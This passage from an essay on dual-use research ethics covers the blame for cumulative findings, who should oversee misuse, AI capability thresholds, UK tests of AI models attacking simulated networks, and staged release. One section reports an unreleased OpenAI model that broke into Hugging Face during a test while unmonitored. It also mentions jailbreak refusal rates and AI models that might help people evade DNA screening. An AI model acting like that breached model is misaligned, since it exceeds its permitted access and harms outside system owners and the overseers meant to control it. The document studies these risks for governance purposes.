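Derek Parfit (1984) takes the idea further in *Reasons and Persons*. In one case, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No single press makes a perceptible difference to anyone, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

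This is a good reply to a scientist who knowingly adds the ninetieth small paper to a dangerous series. It is less convincing against the bonding team. Parfit's torturers know what they are doing together, while scientists in different fields may not know that their results combine. Each paper in a series may also help patients, while the torturers do nothing useful. Small contributions can therefore be wrong together, but mainly when the contributors know or should know about their combined effect, and that effect does more harm than good. A scientist who discovers such a series has a reason to tell the others, since stopping alone would achieve little.

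### Blaming the last contributor

Blaming whoever completes the weapon would make responsibility depend on the order of publication. In the earlier model of four equally difficult steps, the last paper adds 0.9 to the attacker's chance of success, while the first adds only 0.0009. If the same four laboratories had published in the opposite order, the first and last would have swapped figures, even though their work was the same. The rule would also reward laboratories for rushing, since they could escape nearly all the blame by publishing early.

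Responsibility can be divided among four laboratories by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could have done the work, which gives each a share of about 0.25. This seems fairer to the last laboratory, but it ignores what people knew. The first team may have had no idea that a weapon was possible, while the fourth could read the other three papers. The shares also shrink as contributors are added. If the same work appeared in 1,000 papers, each would get a thousandth of the blame, so a team could reduce its share per paper by splitting its results into more papers.

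Each person's share of an outcome can also be a bad guide to decisions, as Parfit shows with a rescue example. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the miners, staying seems to save 25 lives and leaving ten. But if you leave, all 110 people survive.

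Both rules wrongly treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. When two people plan a murder together, each is fully guilty. It makes more sense to ask whether the three premises were true for each laboratory when it acted. The fourth laboratory will usually have more to answer for because it could see more, and the first may have nothing to answer for. A reviewer deciding what to allow next still needs to know how much the next paper adds to the total.

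### Leaving misuse to governments

Many scientists have thought that misuse was none of their business. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Douglas calls this attitude *scientific isolationism*. Some defend it on the grounds that knowledge is valuable for its own sake, but Douglas replies that the uses of knowledge still matter. If knowledge outweighed everything else, governments should pay for hospitals and schools only as far as they helped science to progress.

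He takes another defence more seriously, the *division of moral labour*, in which different people look after different moral concerns. A defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves the court system to reach a just verdict. Similarly, scientists could pursue knowledge while governments or expert bodies considered its misuse. This would avoid duplicating work, give the job to people with security expertise, and allow them to assess whole kinds of research at once.

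Douglas argues that scientists can leave misuse to regulators only if the regulators do their part, and in 2014 he thought that many did not. Even under the best arrangement, he thinks scientists should make a quick check in the rare cases where the risk is clear and severe, because it would take little effort and might prevent a disaster. He concludes that researchers may ignore misuse in most cases, provided that somebody else is dealing with it.

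That condition matters for intermediate results. Because the American policy of July 2026 doesn't cover the yeast method, the method's developers can't assume that an official has considered what it might lead to. But the risk may not be clear enough for Douglas's exception to apply, so closing the gap is mainly up to regulators.

Miller and Selgelid compare five ways of sharing out the decisions.

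| Who decides | Main weakness | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers and editors | Almost no protection against misuse | Reject |
| Institutions' committees on research, researchers and editors on publication | No compulsory licences, training or staff checks | Reject |
| The same people, with compulsory licences, training and staff checks | They still lack secret information and have an interest in publishing | Justifiable |
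| An independent authority of scientists, security experts and ethicists | May drive scientists away from important work | Justifiable |
| The government | Likely to put too much weight on security | Reject |

Miller and Selgelid see no decisive reason to prefer one of the two justifiable options over the other. For intermediate results, the independent authority has an advantage because it could see projects from many institutions and notice when they fit together. Its members could also have access to secret information. But Miller and Selgelid would mainly restrict findings that someone could apply directly to cause harm, and place findings that need significant further research in a lower tier. The bond belongs in the lower tier, so the authority would need an additional duty to look at combinations.

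More recent writing favours several layers of oversight. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) reports that scholars agree that every stakeholder has responsibilities, starting with the researchers themselves. Several layers protect against one careless reviewer, as long as they don't rely on one another. If three layers each catch half of all dangerous projects independently, one project in eight gets through. If reviewers at each layer relax because they count on the other two, and catch only a fifth, about half get through, which is no better than a single layer that catches half. Each layer therefore needs its own job. For example, a researcher might report what the work could produce, while a national body considers who might use it.

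### The victims of withholding

Withholding research can also lead to deaths, so refusing is not necessarily the safe choice. Miller and Selgelid recall that the United States censored research on the medical use of penicillin during the Second World War to keep the new drug's benefits from Germany. Whether or not the war justified the policy, its purpose was to deny sick people a treatment. A board that restricts the bonding method doesn't intend to harm any patient, but if 80 people die waiting for implants, as in the earlier example, the board has to answer for those deaths just as the laboratory would for the victims of an attack.

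Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and on that view the laboratory's duty not to assist an attacker is stronger than its duty to help patients. Glover is sceptical of the distinction. Even people who accept it would have difficulty applying it here, because the laboratory would make the attack easier for somebody else rather than cause it in the ordinary sense. And if another party forces the laboratory to keep a finished treatment secret, that party is preventing help, which looks worse than failing to give it.

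The duty to do beneficial research also becomes more specific as the work progresses. A scientist who has not yet chosen a topic can help people in many ways, and she wrongs no particular patient by choosing a safer topic. Once she has a method that works, patients may be waiting for it and there may be no substitute. Declining to start the work is therefore easier to justify than withholding the finished method, if the danger is equally foreseeable at both times. But the danger is usually harder to foresee at the start, as Collingridge recognised. Late in the work, giving limited access to the method can be better than keeping it secret.

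The same standard of evidence should apply to both groups of possible victims, however many years away the harm to them may be.

### What individuals, institutions and funders owe

Individual researchers don't have to trace every possible use of their work. They should ask for advice before starting if the danger is clear and severe, choose a safer method if one would work nearly as well, and report a result that turns out more dangerous than they expected. How much they should give up depends on how much difference it would make. A leading scientist whose refusal could halt a field has more reason to refuse than a student whom the laboratory would replace within a week. The student still has reason to object, because speaking up may be a smaller sacrifice than leaving and may influence others in the laboratory.

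Institutions can make it easier for researchers to leave a project. A university can let a student change projects without losing a degree, and can give the final decision to people who won't be named on the paper. It is also better placed than any single scientist to notice that two of its laboratories are working on parts of the same dangerous capability. If it notices this and says nothing, it can't excuse itself because each project was harmless on its own.

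Funders bear the most responsibility when they pay for a whole series of studies, because they choose its direction and can change course before anybody's career depends on it. They can't claim that each grant added only a little if they planned the grants together. They can pay for the safer version of an experiment and reduce what researchers lose by holding back. Miller and Selgelid suggest payments or medals for scientists whose work stays unpublished, since scientists who get credit only for published papers have a strong reason to publish. A funder that refuses a project should also record which benefits it expects to lose, so that it can reconsider if no safer research provides them.

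## Judging AI models by what they can do now or by what they may lead to

A large AI company often chooses the research, pays for it and decides whether to release the results. In biology, different people usually do these jobs and can check one another. The company also has to decide what it is judging, because an AI model can keep gaining abilities long after its developer considers it finished.

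### From a training method to an agent

Suppose a company discovers a better way to train AI models and uses it to train one. It may then release the model by letting anyone download its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Somebody else connects the model to a web browser and other software to build an *agent*, a system that works through long tasks with little supervision. A reviewer might have to judge the method, the model, the release of the weights or the agent. Each makes the next easier, and a dangerous ability may show up only in the agent.

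A model's weights are partly like a laboratory's product, because whoever has them can use the model, and partly like a published finding, because people can copy them as easily as a paper. Someone who downloads the weights gets the finished abilities without needing the money, computers and expertise it would take to use a published training method.

Like the Australian mousepox researchers, AI developers can produce a dangerous ability without aiming for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, thinks their skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A rule against research that "seeks" a dangerous result would therefore miss much of the work that leads to one.

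A model can also change after its release. People can train it further, give it better tools or let it work on a problem for longer. If the weights are public, the developer may never learn what others have added.

### How a capability threshold works

Many AI developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of measured ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer usually does four things:

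1. Name an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as attacking well-protected computer networks without human help.
2. Design tests that indicate how close a model is to having it.
3. Set a warning level below the point where the ability becomes dangerous.
4. Decide in advance which safeguards a model needs once it reaches the warning level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create entirely new ways of causing such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

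According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

These definitions describe an eventual capability, but a test can only measure how a model performs on particular tasks. One early threshold for biology was defined by the eventual capability, and another by a test score. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older version of OpenAI's framework, which rated a model Critical if, for example, its help would enable anyone to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it improved accuracy on a set of advanced questions by 25 per cent compared with using Google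 alone.

OpenAI's wording is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test it directly. Anthropic's number is easier to check, but a model might answer the questions well and still be of little use in a laboratory. That is a realistic possibility, since mid-2025 models helped novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

Thresholds also apply only to things a developer can test. When a researcher publishes a better training method, no model has crossed a threshold, even if the method brings a dozen companies closer to one. The yeast method in biology raised the same problem.

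Some laws use computing power instead, which a regulator can know before the model is trained. As Pannu and colleagues describe, an American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ calculations. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Such a limit relies on a forecast that more computing power will bring more dangerous abilities. The forecast can be wrong if a better training method produces the same abilities with less computing power.

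Developers may therefore follow two sets of thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its own thresholds, unlike the legal ones, don't depend on a particular amount of computing power.

### Safety margins

A developer sets the warning level below the dangerous one because it can't test a model continuously and tests can miss things. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. The company aimed for a sixfold margin between the warning level and the dangerous one. In Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company aimed to test at every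 sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. Both companies have since revised these documents.

Anthropic made its margin wider than its interval between tests so that a model just under the warning level could grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short of the danger. This worked only if the company had correctly judged how much more computing power would make the model dangerous, and it had to judge this for a model that did not exist yet.

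How long a margin lasts also depends on how fast AI improves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months.

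Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can handle tasks of a certain length, and a developer sets the warning level at a quarter of that length. The length has to double twice to cover the gap, which takes 16 months at the first rate (doubling every 8 months) and 9.4 months at the second (every 4.7 months). So in three months, the expected time between the warning level and the dangerous level fell by more than six months, although nobody had changed the threshold or the test. Then in April two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either rate had implied.

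The institute cautions that only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two new models completed nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the best models properly. The institute also emphasises that the trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

Choosing a margin thus means judging an eventual capability, even though the developer looks at a present score. A developer who expects faster progress can choose a wider margin. Putting the warning level at a sixteenth of the dangerous length instead of a quarter would double the time available, but the developer would have to restrict models that are still far from dangerous. OpenAI, for example, expects the safety checks on its Astra model to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

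### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had to use its thresholds under pressure in the summer of 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes an expert who argued that if the breach did not reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how that threshold worked. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

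The risk of such an accident is harder to judge than in most biology laboratories. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of what the model could do, so nobody could know in advance exactly how much containment the test required. The developer needed a forecast of the model's abilities just to carry out the step safely.

OpenAI acted earlier with its next model, Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The company had paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Waiting for that conclusion before taking precautions would have defeated the purpose of a safety margin.

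OpenAI did not have to stop when Astra reached Critical. It added safeguards, decided that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and planned to release the model with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer. OpenAI relies on several other layers too, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

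It's hard to say how few failures would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying any level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems fair, because a threshold determines when a developer must add safeguards, but if nobody has defined "sufficiently", the developer can still decide almost anything once the threshold is reached. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can work with a maximum failure rate because they have long records of how aircraft fail.

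OpenAI itself concluded in August that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, and began to rewrite it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would move the decision from the finished model to its training, much as van der Bruggen and his colleagues wanted to move it from the bird flu papers to the grants. It would also leave less to measure, since the relevant abilities might not have appeared yet.

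### The British tests of 2026

AISI tests whether models can take over simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

The institute spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, a network with stronger protection. It worked with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders, unlike those of The Last Ones, did not deliberately leave a way in. The table shows the main results of the series.

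| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 |

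The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The institute notes that abilities can jump noticeably between versions of the same model, so a developer who tests one version and releases another may be relying on the wrong result.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A test that records only success or failure would not have shown this change, which affects how many people could afford to misuse such a model. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

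AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the builders had intended. The results show the models could break into a fairly well-protected network under those conditions. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

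### What a failed test says about the next model

GPT-5.6 was still OpenAI's newest model in July 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy. By 1 September, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. Sol's failures were therefore very poor evidence that such attacks were years away.

A few failures are weak evidence even about the model that failed. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time.

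Long tests can also hide progress. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. With a chance of 0.8 per step, it would complete the whole attack less than once in 1,000 tries. With 0.95 it would succeed about one time in five, and with 0.99 nearly three times in four. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one, but they help explain how a fairly small improvement at each step can turn almost constant failure into regular success.

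Counting completed steps therefore gives an earlier warning than recording only complete attacks. When AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, it also reported that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A record of complete attacks alone would not have shown that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

Separate tests by the security company Irregular suggest the same about Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the "Easy" challenges, 15 per cent of the "Medium" ones and 17 per cent of the "Hard" ones, while Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Sol could therefore do some difficult tasks, despite its record on Zero Energy. The scores are an imperfect guide, because both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels evidently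 don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, which, given what happened with Zero Energy, should reassure people more about Astra than about its successor.

A failed test also shows only that the model failed under that test's conditions. In its work on trends, AISI limits how much text a model can generate on each task to compare results over time, and it warns that this understates what models can do. On its ranges, it allowed about 40 times as much text and found that the models would probably still have improved with a higher limit.

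A developer can accept some of this uncertainty if it can still restrict the model later. It can't recall downloadable weights, so before releasing them it has to allow for everything others may add over the following years. The same score can therefore justify releasing a closed model but not an open one.

Anyone making decisions about closed models also has to consider open ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap lasted, downloadable models would match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, without the safeguards that made OpenAI willing to release it. The institute doesn't know whether open models will keep up with the large jumps since April. It recommends using the gap to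 strengthen defences, which is sensible whether or not they do.

### Models trained on biological data

Chatbots could help someone cause a biological disaster, and so could AI models trained on genetic sequences and proteins, which scientists use to predict or design biological molecules. Pannu and colleagues, most of them biosecurity researchers at Johns Hopkins University, argue that people who test these biological models should learn from decades of experience with dangerous pathogens.

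One proposal starts with the experimental results that American policy already treated as worrying in 2024, such as making a disease more transmissible. It then describes the abilities an AI model would need to help produce each result. Testers would measure those abilities, beginning with any that could contribute to a pandemic. Developers would decide in advance how much ability was unacceptable and what they would do if a model reached that level. They might leave worrying data out of training, restrict who could use the model, or submit it to a government review.

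Pannu and colleagues would test for abilities instead of listing particular pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, but they go out of date and can make people feel safer than they are. The American government reached a similar conclusion when it dropped its list of fifteen agents in 2026. But that policy exempts most purely computational research, so these tests would cover work that American reviewers mostly don't review.

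They also prefer to test for abilities rather than imagine particular attacks, and cite a National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. This avoids much guesswork, but setting a threshold still requires some idea of how someone might use the ability. Otherwise it is hard to say whether a model that succeeds at a worrying task one time in ten is dangerous or merely unreliable.

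Measuring the abilities is harder still. A tester can ask a chatbot questions, but confirming that a genetic sequence designed by a model works requires making it, and making a dangerous one could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. Scientists face the same difficulty with mirror bacteria. For AI models, Pannu and colleagues recommend developing proxies, which are harmless tasks that require a similar ability. A proxy is useful only if success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one, and nobody can check that directly without attempting the dangerous one.

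Testing models one at a time can also miss risks that arise when tools are combined. People increasingly connect chatbots, biological models and automated laboratory equipment, but as of 2025 no published study had assessed how such combinations changed the risk. Two tools that each stay below their thresholds may together let someone do what neither would allow alone. Reviewers faced the same problem with the laboratory that discovered the bond, but with AI the missing advances may already be available to download.

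Pannu and colleagues' tests measure what a model can do today, but the researchers choose which abilities to test by considering catastrophes that haven't happened. When they published their list, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the abilities on it, so much of the list was still a forecast. Pannu and colleagues think it would be very useful to learn that most biological models have none of these abilities, because beneficial research could then go ahead with little delay.

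### Viruses designed with AI

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. People had designed parts of viruses with AI before, but not whole working genomes.

Judged by itself, the result looks benign and possibly valuable. The viruses attack bacteria, not people, and doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team also excluded viruses that infect humans from its models' training data. A reviewer who considered the organism, the containment and the medical purpose would have had little reason to object.

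In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Guerra (2026) treats the creation of new viruses with AI as a sign of a future danger that can still be prevented. Guerra wants layered defences in place before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced" or somebody shows that they work. Szilard gave a similar warning about fission and was right, but the early fears about recombinant DNA did not come true.

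Both views can be reasonable because they support different decisions. The models' current capabilities are a good reason to let the experiment proceed and to publish the medical results. The capabilities they may lead to are a reason to prepare, and perhaps to be careful with the training data and weights of later models. They are a weak reason to suppress the finding that AI can design a working virus, because that finding is already public and keeping it secret would also have kept it from the people who have to prepare.

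### Controlling the physical step

Some people would rather control the point at which a design becomes a physical object than restrict the models. Laboratories often order DNA from specialised companies. Before making the DNA, a company that uses *synthesis screening* checks whether the order resembles something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Checking orders has several advantages over judging models. One is better evidence, which is also the main advantage of judging by the step. The company has a particular order and customer to examine, so it doesn't need to predict what a model may be able to do in three years. It can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from AI, a textbook or the customer's own research. Most users of biological models never notice the check.

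The main objection is that screening has to work every time. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can try another, so one careless supplier can undo much of the good the others do. Screening also can't stop dangers that screeners fail to recognise. False alarms can delay legitimate vaccine research, which often involves the same organisms that screeners look for.

AI may weaken screening. Pannu and colleagues say testers should check whether a model can help people evade it. If they are right to worry, a government can't use screening as a reason to ignore the models. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90 per cent of the people who would misuse it, and screening independently stops 90 per cent of the rest. Then 1 per cent get through. If the model also helps those who get past its safeguards to evade screening, so that screening stops only 50 per cent of them, 5 per cent get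 through.

So testing models for that ability would help protect the screening, and good screening would let developers put fewer restrictions on harmless biological models. Testing and screening are also easier to correct than a decision to publish weights, because companies can update their screening when testers find a weakness.

Cyberattacks are different because they may need no physical materials, so someone with unrestricted access to a model that can break into a network may not need anything from a supplier. The remaining controls are on access to the model and on the networks, where defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

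## Publication, access and staged release

Restricting who can use an AI model is one of many options between publishing a result in full and keeping it secret. Biologists, computer security researchers and AI companies have tried several of them. These options differ in what they keep from attackers, how they burden everyone else, and whether they can be reversed.

### Options between full publication and secrecy

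The American biosecurity board (NSABB) listed the main options for releasing dual-use research in 2007, four years before it reviewed the bird flu papers. Its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* advises that restrictions should be rare. If one seems necessary, the people deciding should consider the content, timing and perhaps distribution of what they release. They can add an explanation of the risks or remove technical details. They can publish immediately or wait for an agreed endpoint, such as a change that makes the information less dangerous. They can let everyone see the work, show it only to people who need it, or keep it from the public altogether.

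Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, use the same three dimensions for AI. They point out that most AI researchers already hold back some of the code, data or models that others would need to repeat their work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. A restriction on security grounds is therefore a smaller break with normal practice than it may seem.

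The table lists the usual combinations. With hosted access, people send requests to a model on the company's computers and never receive its weights.

| Option | What it withholds | Reversible? | Way of judging it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nothing | No | By the step, if no dangerous capability is near |
| Delay | Everything, until a date or event | Yes, until publication | By the capability, if someone can use the time to prepare |
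| Partial publication | Usually the method | No, though the rest can follow later | By the capability, if the method matters more than the finding |
| Disclosure to those who can fix the problem | The problem, from everyone else | Hardly, since the recipients now know it | By the step, if the danger is immediate and a fix is possible |
| Vetted access | Everything, from people who fail the checks | For future use, but not for what users have copied or learned | By the capability, if legitimate users are easy to identify |
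| Hosted access | The model's weights | Mostly, since the company can change or close the service | By the step, since the company can respond to new evidence |
| Staged release | Whatever the next group has not yet received | Between stages | By the capability when choosing the stages, and by the step at each one |
| Secrecy | Everything | Yes, by publishing | By the capability, if the harm could be catastrophic |

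Most of these choices are easy to relax but hard to tighten. Hosted access is an exception because a company can still tighten it after millions of people have started using the model.

The right option for the bonding method depends on when the other three advances are likely to arrive. If they are ten years away, delaying the paper for one year would achieve almost nothing, and delaying it for ten would deprive the surgeons of the bond in the meantime. Vetted access would let implant makers use the method now and keep it away from most other people, with a review when one of the missing advances appears.

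The laboratory would probably decide differently if it used NSABB's questions. The board asks whether a result would have to be combined with other information to pose a threat and, if so, whether that information is already available. The other information needed to make the bond a threat isn't available, so the laboratory would publish.

Vetted access also needs somebody to run it. In 2012 nobody could set up such a system in time for the bird flu papers, whereas an AI company already has customer accounts that it can check and close.

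### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing research on a weakness informs both attackers and the people who could repair it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out how to judge which group gains more.

Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the information and could not have got it otherwise. The biggest gains therefore go to those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Different parts of a release help different people. A new idea matters most to experts, who can write the code themselves. Ready-made code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A developer worried about one of these groups may only need to hold back one part.

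Defenders gain if they learn of a problem they had missed, or if more people start looking for a solution. But this helps only if somebody can find a solution and people can adopt it at a reasonable cost.

Programmers can often write a repair for a software flaw, called a patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also find software flaws fairly easily without help, so secrecy protects less. These are good reasons for the usual practice in computer security, in which a researcher warns the software's maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

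Defenders can't patch the human immune system the way they can patch software. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing a way to make a dangerous virus may help attackers without giving defenders anything they can use. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders build better bomb shelters.

Social weaknesses are also hard to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit they would not want to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls with it, and it would sometimes flag real people.

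These are differences of degree. A biological finding that quickly leads to a treatment is more like a software flaw, and some experts defended the Australian mousepox paper because it might encourage work on drugs. A flaw in an old machine that nobody updates is more like a virus. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing was normal by the standards of computer security, the researcher's own field.

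Some discoveries would fall between these cases. Suppose researchers find a weakness in a short, outdated kind of encryption key that some systems still use. Owners of these keys can already switch to longer ones, and a public warning gives them a reason to hurry. But some old equipment may be hard to update, and attackers will hear the warning too. Owners don't need to know how the attack works to replace their keys, so the researchers can publish the warning at once and withhold the details until most owners have switched.

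Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only the effects on security, so a result that would increase misuse might still be worth publishing for its medical or economic benefits.

They also reject the defence that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to follow, rather than what difference one paper makes. This deals with two laboratories that each use the other as an excuse to publish. It works less well for a laboratory whose rivals will publish regardless, because holding back would delay the benefits of the work while doing little to prevent the harm.

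Shevlane and Dafoe largely favor judging research by its eventual capabilities. They recommend assessing an AI paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it, because a model's weaknesses may disappear in the next version. They don't want reviewers to treat all of AI as one technology, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier carry different risks. A reviewer would have to identify the particular line of research and ask what it is likely to lead to, much as Rappert suggested for biology.

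### What a limited stage is worth

A staged release can save a reviewer from guessing, but only if the early stages supply useful evidence. A hypothetical decision shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose a company could release a new model to everyone, with benefits worth 20. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case full release would also cause a loss of 300. The expected value of releasing it is

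20 − 0.1 × 300 = −10.

The company could instead begin with a small group of users. Suppose this limited stage does no harm, brings benefits of 2 and always reveals whether the model is dangerous. It also delays the full release, which reduces the later benefits from 20 to 15. The company goes ahead if the model is safe and stops if it isn't, so the expected value is

2 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5.

Now suppose the limited stage misses half of the dangerous cases. The company will go ahead 95 per cent of the time, including 5 per cent when the model is dangerous. The expected value falls to

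2 + 0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 300 = 1.25.

The procedure, the users and the delay are the same as before, but almost all the value has gone. The company would now do slightly better to keep the model with the small group forever, which is worth 2. If the stage detected nothing, the value would be −13, which is worse than immediate release because the company would have delayed the release without learning anything.

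Staged release is therefore useful only to the extent that its tests detect problems, and a small group of trustworthy users may detect very little. People chosen because they won't misuse a model provide poor evidence about people who would. A small group can also miss rare problems. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a group that uses the model 1,000 times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while the public may run into it on the first day. The company needs enough testers who are actively trying to cause harm.

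False alarms also reduce the value, which falls from 15.5 to 12.8 if the stage catches every dangerous model but wrongly stops a fifth of the safe ones. Missed dangers reduce it much more, because in this example the loss is 300 for a disaster and only 15 for a wrongly blocked release.

A limited stage can also be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about the model, as long as people use the time to reduce the harm a dangerous release would do. Suppose defenders repair enough weaknesses during the stage to cut that harm from 300 to 100. The value is then 2 + 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 7, compared with −13 if they do nothing.

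### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, comments and product reviews, so it held back the weights of the larger versions. It released the largest that November. OpenAI called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

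Many researchers objected to OpenAI withholding the model. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that one prominent critic suggested this was either futile or a way to create hype. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show that others could easily do the same. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay before disclosing a software flaw, which is often about a month.

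Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides borrowed too much from computer security. A month may be enough to patch a program, but no patch stops readers from believing a false story. Automatic detectors are a partial answer at best. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news so that others could study it, found that articles that had evaded its detector once were harder to catch afterwards. Critics could therefore reasonably doubt the delay because it may have provided time that nobody could put to much use, though this was not the reason they usually gave.

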